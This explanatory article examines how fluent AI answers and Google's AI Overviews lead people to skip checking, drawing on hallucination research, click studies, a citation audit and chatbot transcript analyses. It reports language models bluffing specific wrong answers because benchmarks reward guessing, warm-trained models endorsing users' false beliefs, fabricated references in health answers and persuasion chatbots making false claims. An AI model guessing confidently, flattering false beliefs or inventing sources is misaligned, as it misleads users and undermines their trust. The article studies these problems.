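# How plausible AI answers mislead people and discourage them from checking

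## Why people stop looking once they have an answer

For about twenty-five years, looking something up on the Web meant typing a query, reading one or more of the pages listed and putting the answer together oneself. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini now put the answer together for the user, as do the AI-written summaries that Google places on some of its search results pages. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) surveys this shift from the perspectives of publishers, providers and users. The shift saves time, but it also removes the step in which users would see who made a claim and whether another page agreed.

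All these products run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces an answer word by word. Some answers contain hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that the model presents as fact. Most hallucinations are plausible, meaning that they look right to the reader.

Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, separates trust from reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) applies this distinction to chatbots. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on an answer or adopting it. Someone can distrust a chatbot and still paste its answer into an email because the deadline is in ten minutes. Overreliance means adopting an answer that is wrong. Checking means any step that tests an answer, such as opening a source, searching elsewhere or asking for evidence.

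### How a language model comes to a confident wrong answer

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word; the system picks one, appends it and repeats. Sadeddine and colleagues describe how the provider puts hidden instructions before the user's question, and how recent systems also fetch Web pages that match the question and add them to the text before generating the answer. No step in this basic loop tests whether the finished sentence is true.

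In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a model learns the patterns of an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. That hardly matters for spelling, because spelling follows regular patterns and the errors disappear as models grow. But a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the date appears once or never in the training text, the model has almost no information about it, and a wrong date fits the sentence as well as the right one.

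*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's summary, makes this intuition precise by proving a lower bound on how often a language model generates errors. The proof starts with the easier task of sorting a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. Any language model can do this if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it missorts statements, minus some correction terms that are usually small. So where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, as with birthdays, the model must also generate errors.

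The same argument leads to a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). After pretraining, the hallucination rate on arbitrary facts should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect made-up dates for at least a fifth of birthdays. This holds even if the training text contains no falsehoods, and real training text contains many.

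A model could avoid all of this by outputting "I don't know". Developers try to encourage this more honest behaviour in the second stage, post-training, and Kalai and colleagues blame their limited success on the tests that developers compete on. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

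Scoring AI models only on correct answers hides how often they are wrong. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. If only correct answers count, o4-mini leads by two points. If each wrong answer also subtracts a point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

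The proposed fix is to state a confidence target, t, in each test question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a chance q of being right can expect q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is less than 90% confident would score better on average by answering "I don't know".

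The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but there is less evidence that chatbots guess when unsure *because* the tests reward guessing. The two models in the SimpleQA comparison differ in many ways besides how their makers graded them, and OpenAI itself writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Some wrong answers are also not guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a test on which models reproduce familiar human misconceptions. The training text contains ample support for those errors, and a model could output them with high confidence. Searching the Web reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues note that the scoring still favours a guess whenever the search finds no answer.

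Developers can also add errors unintentionally, such as by training a model to sound warm. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that this training makes a model err more often and makes it more likely to endorse a user's false belief. The warm model's reply about Hitler's supposed escape to Argentina said there was no definitive proof, but then offered declassified documents in support.

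When a language model bluffs, its answer tends to be specific. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. A user who asked only once would see a precise date and wouldn't know that the model might give another if asked again.

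### Why fluent prose looks like competence

Most people cannot test most claims directly, so they judge the source. Style is a decent clue with human authors, since a person who can explain a tax rule clearly, with the right thresholds and dates, has usually spent some time studying tax rules. This clue fails with language models, which produce an equally smooth paragraph whether their training text covered the subject a million times or once. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus reviews the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new kind of problem for anyone deciding what to believe.

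In a 2026 test of the effect of wording, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers (Radboud University, *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*).

Readers may still have noticed the errors. The two chatbots would score level if readers marked one down for falsehood and up by about as much for eloquence. Curt answers also tend to explain less, so some readers may have been rewarding the explanation more than the style. And people may not rely on a chatbot just because they rate it highly. Even so, the level scores are bad news for anyone who hopes that readers will sort good answers from bad by feel, because a language model can write polished prose more easily than it can get the facts right.

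Penn State researchers found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more users trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). They attribute this to a chatty style softening people's normally low opinion of machines' intuition and judgment. University College Dublin describes a study in which one group looked up answers with ChatGPT and another with Google. The Google group got more answers right, but people were more likely to trust what ChatGPT told them, including some wrong statements about politicians' sexual orientation.

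Confidence has a less uniform effect. Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot?* describes an experiment with 24 participants in which confident answers made the chatbot seem more competent, but some participants became sceptical when it sounded too sure and could not support its answers. Politeness may even help people notice errors. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot modestly improved their ability to spot its hallucinations.

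References are a stronger cue than tone, because a list of sources seems to show that somebody has already done the checking. A recent test put 250 health questions to chatbots and then asked for ten scientific references at a time. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) reports that no chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts, with faults ranging from wrong authors to papers that do not exist. Roughly half the answers were problematic to some degree, and the chatbots declined to answer only twice, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that the researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the one-half figure should not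 be applied to everyday use. The number of refusals is more telling, because one would hope for more of them when questions are designed to trip a chatbot up.

People deferred to machines long before chatbots existed, and human-factors researchers call this automation bias. They divide it into errors of omission, where an operator misses a problem because the automated system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where the operator follows a wrong instruction from the system despite evidence against it. *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, a self-published essay (Vidotto, 2026), lists excessive reliance on automation among the reasons fluent machine text can leave readers feeling that someone set out to deceive them. The older idea only partly fits chatbots, because a chatbot user often has nothing in view except the answer, whereas a pilot with a faulty warning system can still see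 other instruments.

### The decision to check

Checking takes effort, and many answers are right, so sensible people don't check everything. Biswas and Lin draw on research into how people look for information to suggest that checking depends on how valuable it is, how much effort it takes and what is at stake. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these factors might fit together, though it isn't meant to describe how users actually decide.

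Let p be the chance, as the user sees it, that the answer is right. Let d be the chance that a check would catch an error if there is one, L the loss from acting on an error, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the passport office closes. A wrong answer would waste a 50-minute trip, so L = 50. Checking the office's website takes 2 minutes and would expose an error 80% of the time, so c = 2 and d = 0.8. The left-hand side is then (1 − p) × 40, which exceeds 2 as long as p is below 0.95. Once the user is more than 95% sure of the answer, checking takes more time than they would expect it to save.

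Now suppose the user puts p, the probability that the answer is right, at 0.97 when the true figure is 0.85. The user expects a check to take 2 minutes and save an average of only 0.03 × 40 = 1.2, so the user skips it. In fact, it would have saved an average of 0.15 × 40 = 6 minutes. The user reasoned correctly from an estimate of p that was too high, and fluent wording and tidy references push that estimate up.

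Knowing how often a chatbot is right overall doesn't tell a user which answers to check. Suppose a user asks 95 questions about well-documented matters, which the chatbot gets right 99% of the time, and five about obscure ones, which it gets right 40% of the time. Overall, it is right about 96% of the time. A user who knows that figure but sees equally confident answers to all 100 questions will check none of them. Yet if a wrong answer wastes 40 minutes, checking would save an average of 24 minutes (0.6 × 40) on each of the five obscure questions. If the chatbot answered "I don't know" to those five, the user would know which ones to look up. The guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe removes that signal, so it does more damage than the error rate alone suggests.

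The kind of check also matters. Asking the chatbot "are you sure?" takes perhaps 12 seconds, so c = 0.2. But the question goes back to the system that produced the claim, and it may catch only one error in ten. With d = 0.1, the threshold is p = 0.96, almost the same as for the website. The two checks therefore look about equally worthwhile to the user, even though asking the chatbot may miss nine errors in ten.

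People are less flexible than the formula predicts. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that some users always fact-check and others never do, which looks more like habit than a calculation made for each question.

All this makes overreliance hard to measure. A user who correctly believes that each answer has a 97% chance of being right, and reasonably skips the check, will still adopt three wrong answers in every hundred. All three count as overreliance by the usual definition, though none is evidence of poor judgment. To show that people check too little, a researcher would need to know how often the system is right, how often users think it is right, how much harm an error does them and how much effort a check takes. Few settings provide all of this information. In a laboratory, a wrong quiz answer may have almost no consequences for the participant, so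 skipping the check is rational, even if the same person would check a drug dose at home. Real conversations have real stakes, but the records that Biswas and Lin analysed do not show which links users clicked or what they searched for in another window. The gap between how often people adopt right answers and how often they adopt wrong ones is a more useful measure than the number of wrong answers adopted. If the gap is close to zero, people are not telling the two apart, whatever their reasons for not looking further.

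### Errors nobody intended, and answers made to order

A false answer can reach a user even when nobody wanted it to. *New sources of inaccuracy?* lists Air Canada's chatbot, which misled a customer about bereavement fares, and OpenAI's Whisper, a transcription program that inserted fabricated content into records of medical conversations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court sanctioned attorneys who had submitted fictitious legal authorities from an AI system. Neither Air Canada nor the attorneys had any use for the false information.

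In other cases, someone instructs the system to push a conclusion. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes experiments in which researchers had chatbots campaign for a candidate in short conversations with voters. This is persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by misleading people or bypassing their judgment, though philosophers disagree about the exact definition.

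Readers are in much the same position whether a false answer is accidental or deliberate, because either way the answer is fluent and checking it takes effort. Accidental errors cluster where the training text is thin or mistaken, or where the question is unusual, so a user could in principle learn to be wary there. Someone who instructs the model to mislead can put the falsehood wherever it is most useful to them, including on subjects where people already feel sure or where checking takes an afternoon.

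The two kinds of case are not always easy to separate. Some of the campaigning chatbots, which were instructed to persuade people, also made false claims. One explanation in the Science News article is that a chatbot told to supply a great many facts eventually runs out of accurate ones.

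## Google's AI summaries and the clicks that no longer happen

Google introduced AI Overviews, its search summaries, in 2024. They usually sit at the top of the results page, with links to some of the Web pages they draw on. By mid-2025 Google was reporting more than 2 billion users. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, point out that many of these users may not realise a machine wrote the summaries. AI Overviews appear whether or not anyone asked for them, like the unrequested advice that researchers have tested in the laboratory. A browser records which page the user opens after seeing one.

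### What people did after seeing a summary

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzes 68,879 distinct Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults, who let a tracking app log the address of every web page they visited. Because the log held only addresses, Pew had every search run again in April and found that an AI summary appeared for 18% of them. Pew then looked up the next address in the person's log after each search.

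People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

Some news coverage treated this as cause and effect. "It's official: Google's AI Overviews are eating search," wrote Fortune (2025).

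Pew's percentages are less precise than they look. Pew counted a session as over once someone had left the browser for five seconds, even if only to answer a text message. It counted a click on a result only if the next address matched a link on the results page it collected in April. If the results had changed since the search in March, Pew would have recorded a real click as leaving Google for some other site. That may be one reason Pew's click rates are so low. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, which found that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside site. That means about a third did end in a click, twice Pew's rate for pages without summaries.

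The late re-run must also have mislabelled some pages as having or lacking a summary. Unless those mistakes were linked to clicking, they mixed the two groups and shrank the gap between them, so they are unlikely to have created it.

The 1% figure is probably a little low as well, because Pew matched only the first three links in each summary. Its researchers add in an academic paper on the same data that a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more" (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*). Even if the true figure were several times higher, people would still rarely open a cited source.

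### The kind of question people ask

Google is more likely to show a summary for long searches and questions. In Pew's data, a summary appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of searches of ten words or more. Searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why" got one 60% of the time. Someone who types "how many ounces are in a pint" wants a number and may not have meant to open a page, while someone who types "facebook" wants to go to Facebook. The first search is more likely to get a summary, and it would be less likely to end in a click even if nobody read the summaries.

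Chapekis and colleagues tried to allow for this with a regression. They estimated the odds of a click (the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click) while controlling for whether the query began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how many words it had. The model also gave each person their own baseline, and someone one standard deviation above the average had about five times the average odds of clicking.

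With these controls, the coefficient for the presence of a summary is −0.68 on the log-odds scale. Since e^−0.68 is about 0.51, the odds of a click are roughly half as high when a summary appears, nearly the same ratio as in the raw percentages.

That coefficient, however, describes short keyword searches. In the model, the association varies with the query and weakens as queries get longer. If length enters as a plain word count, the relevant coefficients for a ten-word question containing a noun and a verb add up to about −0.24, which means the odds of a click are only about 21% lower. Some of those added terms are statistically uncertain, but the gap seems to be smallest for the long questions that most often trigger a summary.

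No regression on these features can account for what the searcher wanted. "Passport renewal fee" and "passport renewal form" both have three words and neither begins with a question word, but the first searcher wants a number and the second wants a document to open. If Google summarises the first kind of search more often, searches with summaries will get fewer clicks even if the summaries themselves don't discourage clicking. Chapekis and colleagues accept that their data cannot support a causal claim.

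### Hiding the summaries

Researchers need to remove summaries at random to separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the question. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this with a Chrome extension that edits Google's results page as it loads. They recruited US adults through Prolific, a site where people take part in research for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine, use only Chrome as their browser, and have a recent browsing history that showed regular activity. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people took part for two weeks each.

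The extension assigned each person at random to one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. The remaining 295 got Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like interface, for all their searches. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so guessing the study's purpose can have changed the behavior of only a few of them.

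Even when the extension hid a summary, it recorded that Google had tried to show one. This let Agarwal and Sen compare the same kind of search in both groups, with and without the summary on the screen.

They posted a first draft in April 2026 and revised it in June, and the two versions differ slightly. The main results below are the later ones, which Agarwal (2026) presented in July under a new title, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the revision in detail. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it made 0.37 clicks per search to outside websites, and people who couldn't made 0.62. The summaries thus cut clicks by 39.8%. They also raised the share of zero-click searches, after which the user opens none of the results, from 54% to 73%, a relative increase of 34.5%. (The April draft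 had 0.38 and 0.61 clicks per search, a cut of 38%, and a rise of 33% in zero-click searches.)

Searches that triggered no summary served as a placebo test. The extension had nothing to hide on them, so the two groups should have clicked at similar rates. They averaged 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search in the April draft, a difference that chance could explain. Clicks on advertisements did not change either.

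The placebo searches also help with Pew's problem. With summaries hidden, searches that would have triggered one drew 0.61 clicks each, and all other searches drew 0.66. The kind of question therefore made only a small difference in this sample, and a simple comparison like Pew's, between pages with and without summaries, would have been roughly accurate.

Over two weeks, people in the control group each made about 98 searches and visited about 16 outside pages from the searches that showed a summary. People who weren't shown summaries each visited about 23 or 24 outside pages from the equivalent searches.

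Nearly all of the effect came from summaries in the top position, where Google puts more than 87% of them. Hiding those raised clicks by 88%, while hiding summaries further down the page had no measurable effect. But Google chose the positions, so the lower summaries may have appeared on searches where people would have clicked anyway. The first ordinary result gained the most clicks when summaries were hidden, rising from 0.12 to 0.23 per search in the April draft.

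Searches for information, which made up 71% of the total, led to an average of 0.26 more clicks without the summary. Searches to reach a particular site or buy something showed no clear change, but there were fewer of them and the estimates are noisy.

Before the experiment, participants rated how comfortable they were with AI tools and how much they trusted AI-generated information. In the April draft, hiding summaries added about 0.28 clicks per search among the more comfortable people and 0.15 among the rest. The difference between people with more and less trust was smaller and could be due to chance, so stated trust was at best a weak guide to who relied on the summaries.

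AI Mode seemed to reduce clicks further, to 0.36 per search across all searches, compared with 0.53 in the control group. But many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, and those who stayed rated their searches more than a point lower on a five-point scale. The figure therefore describes people willing to put up with AI Mode, and Agarwal and Sen treat it as exploratory.

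At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. The control group and the group without summaries both averaged about 4 out of 5, with no measurable difference on any of the three questions.

The experiment covered only desktop computers, and paid volunteers who browse a lot may not be typical. Still, the proportional loss is close to what Pew found in a very different sample. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also cite a comparison of English Wikipedia with other language editions, which estimated that English articles lost about 15% of their traffic. That figure is smaller, but it counts all visits to an article, including those from searches that triggered no summary.

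### Google's objections

Google told Search Engine Journal that the Pew study used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic". It also said that AI features lead people to ask more questions. It told MediaPost that it sends billions of clicks to websites every day and had seen no significant overall drop. Search Engine Journal questioned the study's sample size and noted that a summary can change from one search to the next.

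Pew recruits its panel from a list of postal addresses and weighted the data to match the US population, according to Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, so the sample is not an obvious weakness. The queries of 900 people in one month could still be unusual. Aaron Smith of Pew told BBC News that the findings were broadly in line with those of web analytics firms, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*. This is somewhat reassuring, although most of those firms' studies, like Pew's, cannot easily establish cause and effect. The randomised experiment is better evidence that Pew's result was not peculiar to its sample, because it found a similar proportional fall with different people and different queries.

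Google's point about total traffic can still be true. Over all searches, including the majority with no summary, the April draft reports 0.64 clicks per search in the group without summaries and 0.52 in the control group, a fall of about 19%. If people made 23% more searches, total clicks would return to their earlier level. Publishers would then notice no loss, even though people would read less for each question they asked.

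The experiment found no clear evidence that summaries make people search more. The group without summaries made about five fewer searches per person, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 22 fewer to 12 more. Summaries could therefore still cause a moderate increase, and two weeks is a short time for a habit to change.

In August 2025, Engadget reports, Google also argued that some questions, such as those about sports scores, need no click, and that people who do click after reading a summary want to go deeper, so their clicks are more valuable. In the June revision, Agarwal and Sen checked whether these clicks were more valuable by recording how often visitors went straight back to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of these measures differed between the groups. They didn't measure purchases or subscriptions,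 so part of Google's argument remains untested.

### How well the summaries match their sources

How much the missing clicks matter depends partly on what people would have found by clicking. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, about half of them on sport, and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model split each summary into single factual claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages, producing 98,020 verdicts. Two people rejudged a sample of 100, chosen to include more of the rarer verdicts, and agreed with the model on 98.

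The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim, and for 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted one another. The retrieved text did not address the remaining 7.0%.

One summary described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to the source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Readers can easily catch such an error by opening the source, but it is almost impossible to notice otherwise.

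A typical summary contains about a dozen claims, so even a low rate of unsupported claims can affect many summaries. The sources supported every claim in 42% of the summaries, while the other 58% had at least one claim that the sources contradicted or didn't mention. In just under 3%, the sources supported fewer than half the claims.

An unsupported claim may still be true, which is easy to forget when reading the 7.0% figure in particular. One summary stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were on sale through AXS. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, so Google had attached the wrong sources or none to that claim, but AXS may still have been selling tickets.

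The researchers' software also couldn't read everything that Google could, because it skipped YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which often block automated visitors. About 60% of the contradicted or unaddressed claims came from summaries that cited at least one such site. If the unread pages supported all of those claims, the combined rate of 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%.

Live information caused another kind of false alarm. On climate-related searches, the sources supported only 48% of claims, mainly because many of those searches asked for a weather forecast. The software fetched the cited pages hours or days later, after the temperatures on them had changed, so Google's summaries may have been correct when they were written.

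A claim can match its source and still be false if the source is wrong, and the researchers in this audit didn't check whether the claims were true. They compared the credibility of the sources, using ratings of news sites on a scale from 0 to 1. Sites cited in the summaries averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for all the sites on the first page of results. But the top result alone scored 0.78, against 0.74 for the summaries' sources on the same searches. The top result also lost the most clicks in the experiment, so the page that people no longer open is, if anything, slightly more credible than the pages cited in the summary.

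Google has written that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". The audit can't confirm or refute this because it didn't test other systems by the same method. It does show that retrieving pages before writing doesn't prevent all errors, and late fetching and unread pages are unlikely to fully explain the 2.7% contradiction rate.

### Whether a lost click is a lost check

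Some lost clicks don't harm the user. If the summary gives a museum's correct closing time, the user would only find the same time on the museum's website.

People also do not always check a claim when they click a link. Before AI summaries existed, a person could open the top result and believe it without checking it against another source. The median AI Overview in the audit cited eight pages, more than most people would open. However, a reader who relies on the summary misses the original passage, including its author's doubts and the text that follows.

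The satisfaction ratings don't settle whether the summaries helped. Participants who lost them were neither more nor less satisfied, which suggests that the summaries weren't saving people much trouble and that people didn't value the extra pages they visited without them. Satisfaction is also a bad test of whether someone ended up with the right answer, because a person with the wrong filing deadline is content until the deadline passes. Agarwal and Sen did not ask participants what they had learned.

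The average visit length was no lower in the group without summaries, which suggests that people shown summaries missed some real reading as well as quick lookups. If the extra visits in the group without summaries had mostly been to find a single fact and leave, they should have pulled the average down. The measure is crude, since a page left open but unread counts as a long visit.

People with summaries might also have checked in other ways, such as by searching again with different words. If they had done this often, the control group would have searched more, but the experiment found no clear difference. It could have missed a small increase, and it could not have detected people asking a colleague.

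Even the rarity of clicks on cited sources doesn't prove that people are careless, because some checks take more time than they save, as in the passport office example. At the audit's contradiction rate of 2.7%, a one-minute check that always exposes a contradiction saves an average of 0.27 minutes if the error would waste ten minutes, and 13 minutes if it would waste a 480-minute working day. Pew's 1% figure combines both cases, so it cannot show whether people opened the sources when checking was worth the time.

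In their ProMarket article on the revised results, Agarwal and Sen add that links inside the summaries brought in only about 8% of all clicks, and they suggest making those links more prominent. We can safely conclude that AI Overviews cause people to open fewer outside pages. Some of the unopened pages would probably have corrected something the reader now believes, though nobody has measured this.

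### When the summary takes a side

The browsing studies recorded people's clicks, not their opinions. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite a controlled experiment that examined opinions directly. For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 US adults a mock results page in April 2025 on one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food.

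Every page on a given topic showed the same twelve results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. The control group saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a summary of about 100 words, either at the top or in the middle of the page. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the summary from the twelve results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. All the information in the summary was therefore also available to the control group.

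Participants then rated the product or practice on a six-point scale, with endpoints such as bad and good. Those who saw a summary of the benefits rated it 0.38 points higher than the control group, and those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points lower. Each shift is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but a one-paragraph summary left two groups with the same twelve results nearly 0.8 points apart.

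The harm summaries also changed people's stated intentions and policy views. The benefit summaries had no statistically significant effect on either. Summaries placed at the top changed attitudes somewhat more than those placed in the middle, mainly for the harm version, but placement made no clear difference to intentions or policy views.

The benefit summaries worked best on people who said they knew little about the topic and on people who generally trusted AI more. The effect on the first group is more worrying, since people usually search for things they don't know much about.

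The study's design can't show whether people's views shifted because an AI had written the summary or because the summary repeated one side of the argument in a convenient form. No group saw the same paragraph under a human editor's name, and that version might have worked just as well. People spent about as long on the page with or without a summary, so extra reading time doesn't explain the shift.

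The results on the mock page were not clickable, so participants could not check claims they doubted, and they answered the questionnaire immediately afterwards. Xu, Dash and colleagues mention a later experiment with working links. The summaries in their study were also deliberately one-sided. Google's may often be more balanced, but the audit of 98,020 claims does not show whether they are, because a summary can match its sources sentence by sentence and still omit half of their content.

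## How often users question answers in real chatbot conversations

Chatbot transcripts often show whether users doubted an answer, because they include the user's next message. Browsing logs can show whether someone opened a source, but not what they thought of the answer. Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's reply to it.

The pairs come from 98,007 conversations in two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people shared publicly. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats without names.

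A language model classified each pair by whether the answer contained a testable claim or recommendation and whether the user's reply engaged with it. This left 368,644 pairs, and the model labelled each reply as accepting, checking or challenging. Biswas and Lin illustrate the labels with an invented answer: "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." A user who replies "Where does it say that?" is checking, one who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging, and one who just carries on is accepting.

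Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). That is far more than the 1% of visits on which Pew's searchers clicked a source cited in a summary, but questioning the chatbot is easier than opening a source and is a weaker check.

The 28.7% also leaves out everyone who read an answer and left, because it covers only answers followed by another message from the user. In a random sample of 100,000 English-language WildChat conversations, Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, found that the user sent only one message in 63% of them. Some of those users were presumably satisfied, and others may have checked elsewhere. The transcripts don't record checking outside the chat, so even a user who looked up the official notice counts as accepting the answer if their next message raises no doubt.

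The labels are imperfect too. One person reviewed 200 examples of each and agreed with the model on 89% of the checks, 92% of the challenges and 81% of the acceptances. The true rate of checks and challenges would be about 42% if every wrongly labelled acceptance was really one of them, and about 26% if the only mistakes were acceptances mislabelled as checks or challenges. The conversations also aren't a random sample of chatbot use. People probably share the ones they find impressive, funny or infuriating, and WildChat's users knew that strangers might read theirs.

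### Sources named but not shown

The answer about the deadline refers to an official notice without showing it. To see how common this is, Biswas and Lin searched the answers for wording that appeals to research, experts, reports or some other outside authority. They found such wording in 31.9% of answers, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Answers that appealed to an authority were hardly more likely than others to include a web address.

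The search for authority wording produced some false matches. A reviewer judged 67% of about 20 matches correct, which would bring the 31.9% down to about 21% and the ratio to 16 to 1. That sample is very small, and Biswas and Lin give a range of 10 to 1 up to 20 to 1.

A bigger problem is that users may have seen sources that the saved transcripts don't contain. The ChatGPT and Gemini records in ShareChat have no field for sources displayed outside the text. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's answers contain a web address, compared with 2.5% of WildChat's, even though Perplexity is built around searching the Web. This is probably because Perplexity puts its sources in separate panels. Its records preserve some of those sources, and about 60% of the Perplexity answers with citation-like wording came with a link or a saved source. The gap that users saw was therefore probably much narrower than 24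 to 1, at least on Perplexity.

When an answer mentions an official notice without linking to it, users are less likely to check the answer. The mention can make them more confident that the answer is right, but they still have to find the notice themselves, so checking takes as much effort as before. A link would reduce that effort, although the linked page might not support the claim.

### Which answers get questioned

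Users might question an answer less when it sounds authoritative. Biswas and Lin compared answers with and without each of eleven features, controlling for the conversation's topic, the length of the answer, the chatbot model and how far the conversation had gone. The table gives the main results as ratios. If users normally check 10 answers for every 70 they accept, a ratio of 1.10 means they check 11 for every 70 they accept when the feature is present.

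| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Declines part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Contains a web address (estimated with coarser controls) | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Contains a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggests that the user check | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Invokes an outside authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
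| Expresses strong confidence | 0.96 | 1.08 |

Users question answers slightly more often when the wording appeals to authority, and the 0.96 for confident wording is indistinguishable from no association. These results count against the idea that an authoritative tone discourages questions, but they can't refute it, because chatbots may appeal to research mostly on contested subjects, where users would have asked questions anyway. The figure for web addresses has a similar problem, since users who have already asked for sources will receive more links and may well keep asking. Experiments that add sources at random can separate these explanations.

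Most of the associations are also weak. Biswas and Lin tested how well all eleven features together predict the user's next move, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The features scored 0.551. The topic, the purpose of the first message and the stage of the conversation scored slightly higher, at 0.592, and everything combined scored only 0.621.

How users react to some features of an answer depends on the task. When people wanted technical help, they challenged uncertain answers less often than other answers (a ratio of 0.86) and checked them slightly more. People may be more likely to respond to "It may be the driver" with a follow-up question than with an argument. When people were looking for information, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was almost three times as high if the chatbot refused.

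Questioning is also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most heavily questioned tenth of conversations with at least five testable exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. The task may explain some of this. Even a trusting user will complain repeatedly if the chatbot's code keeps crashing, and technical conversations were almost three times as likely as writing conversations to be in this group. The pattern resembles the all-or-nothing habit that Yazan and colleagues reported, but it doesn't show that individual users have that habit, because the data describe conversations rather than people.

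A finished-looking product may discourage questions more than any particular phrase. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. In 12.3% of them, Claude produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code. Users in these conversations gave more detailed instructions than other users but were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), question the reasoning (3.1 points) or point out missing context (5.2 points). The finished look may not fully explain these differences, since people can test an app by running it, which the transcript wouldn't record, and a page layout may contain no facts to check.

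### Failures that drew no complaint

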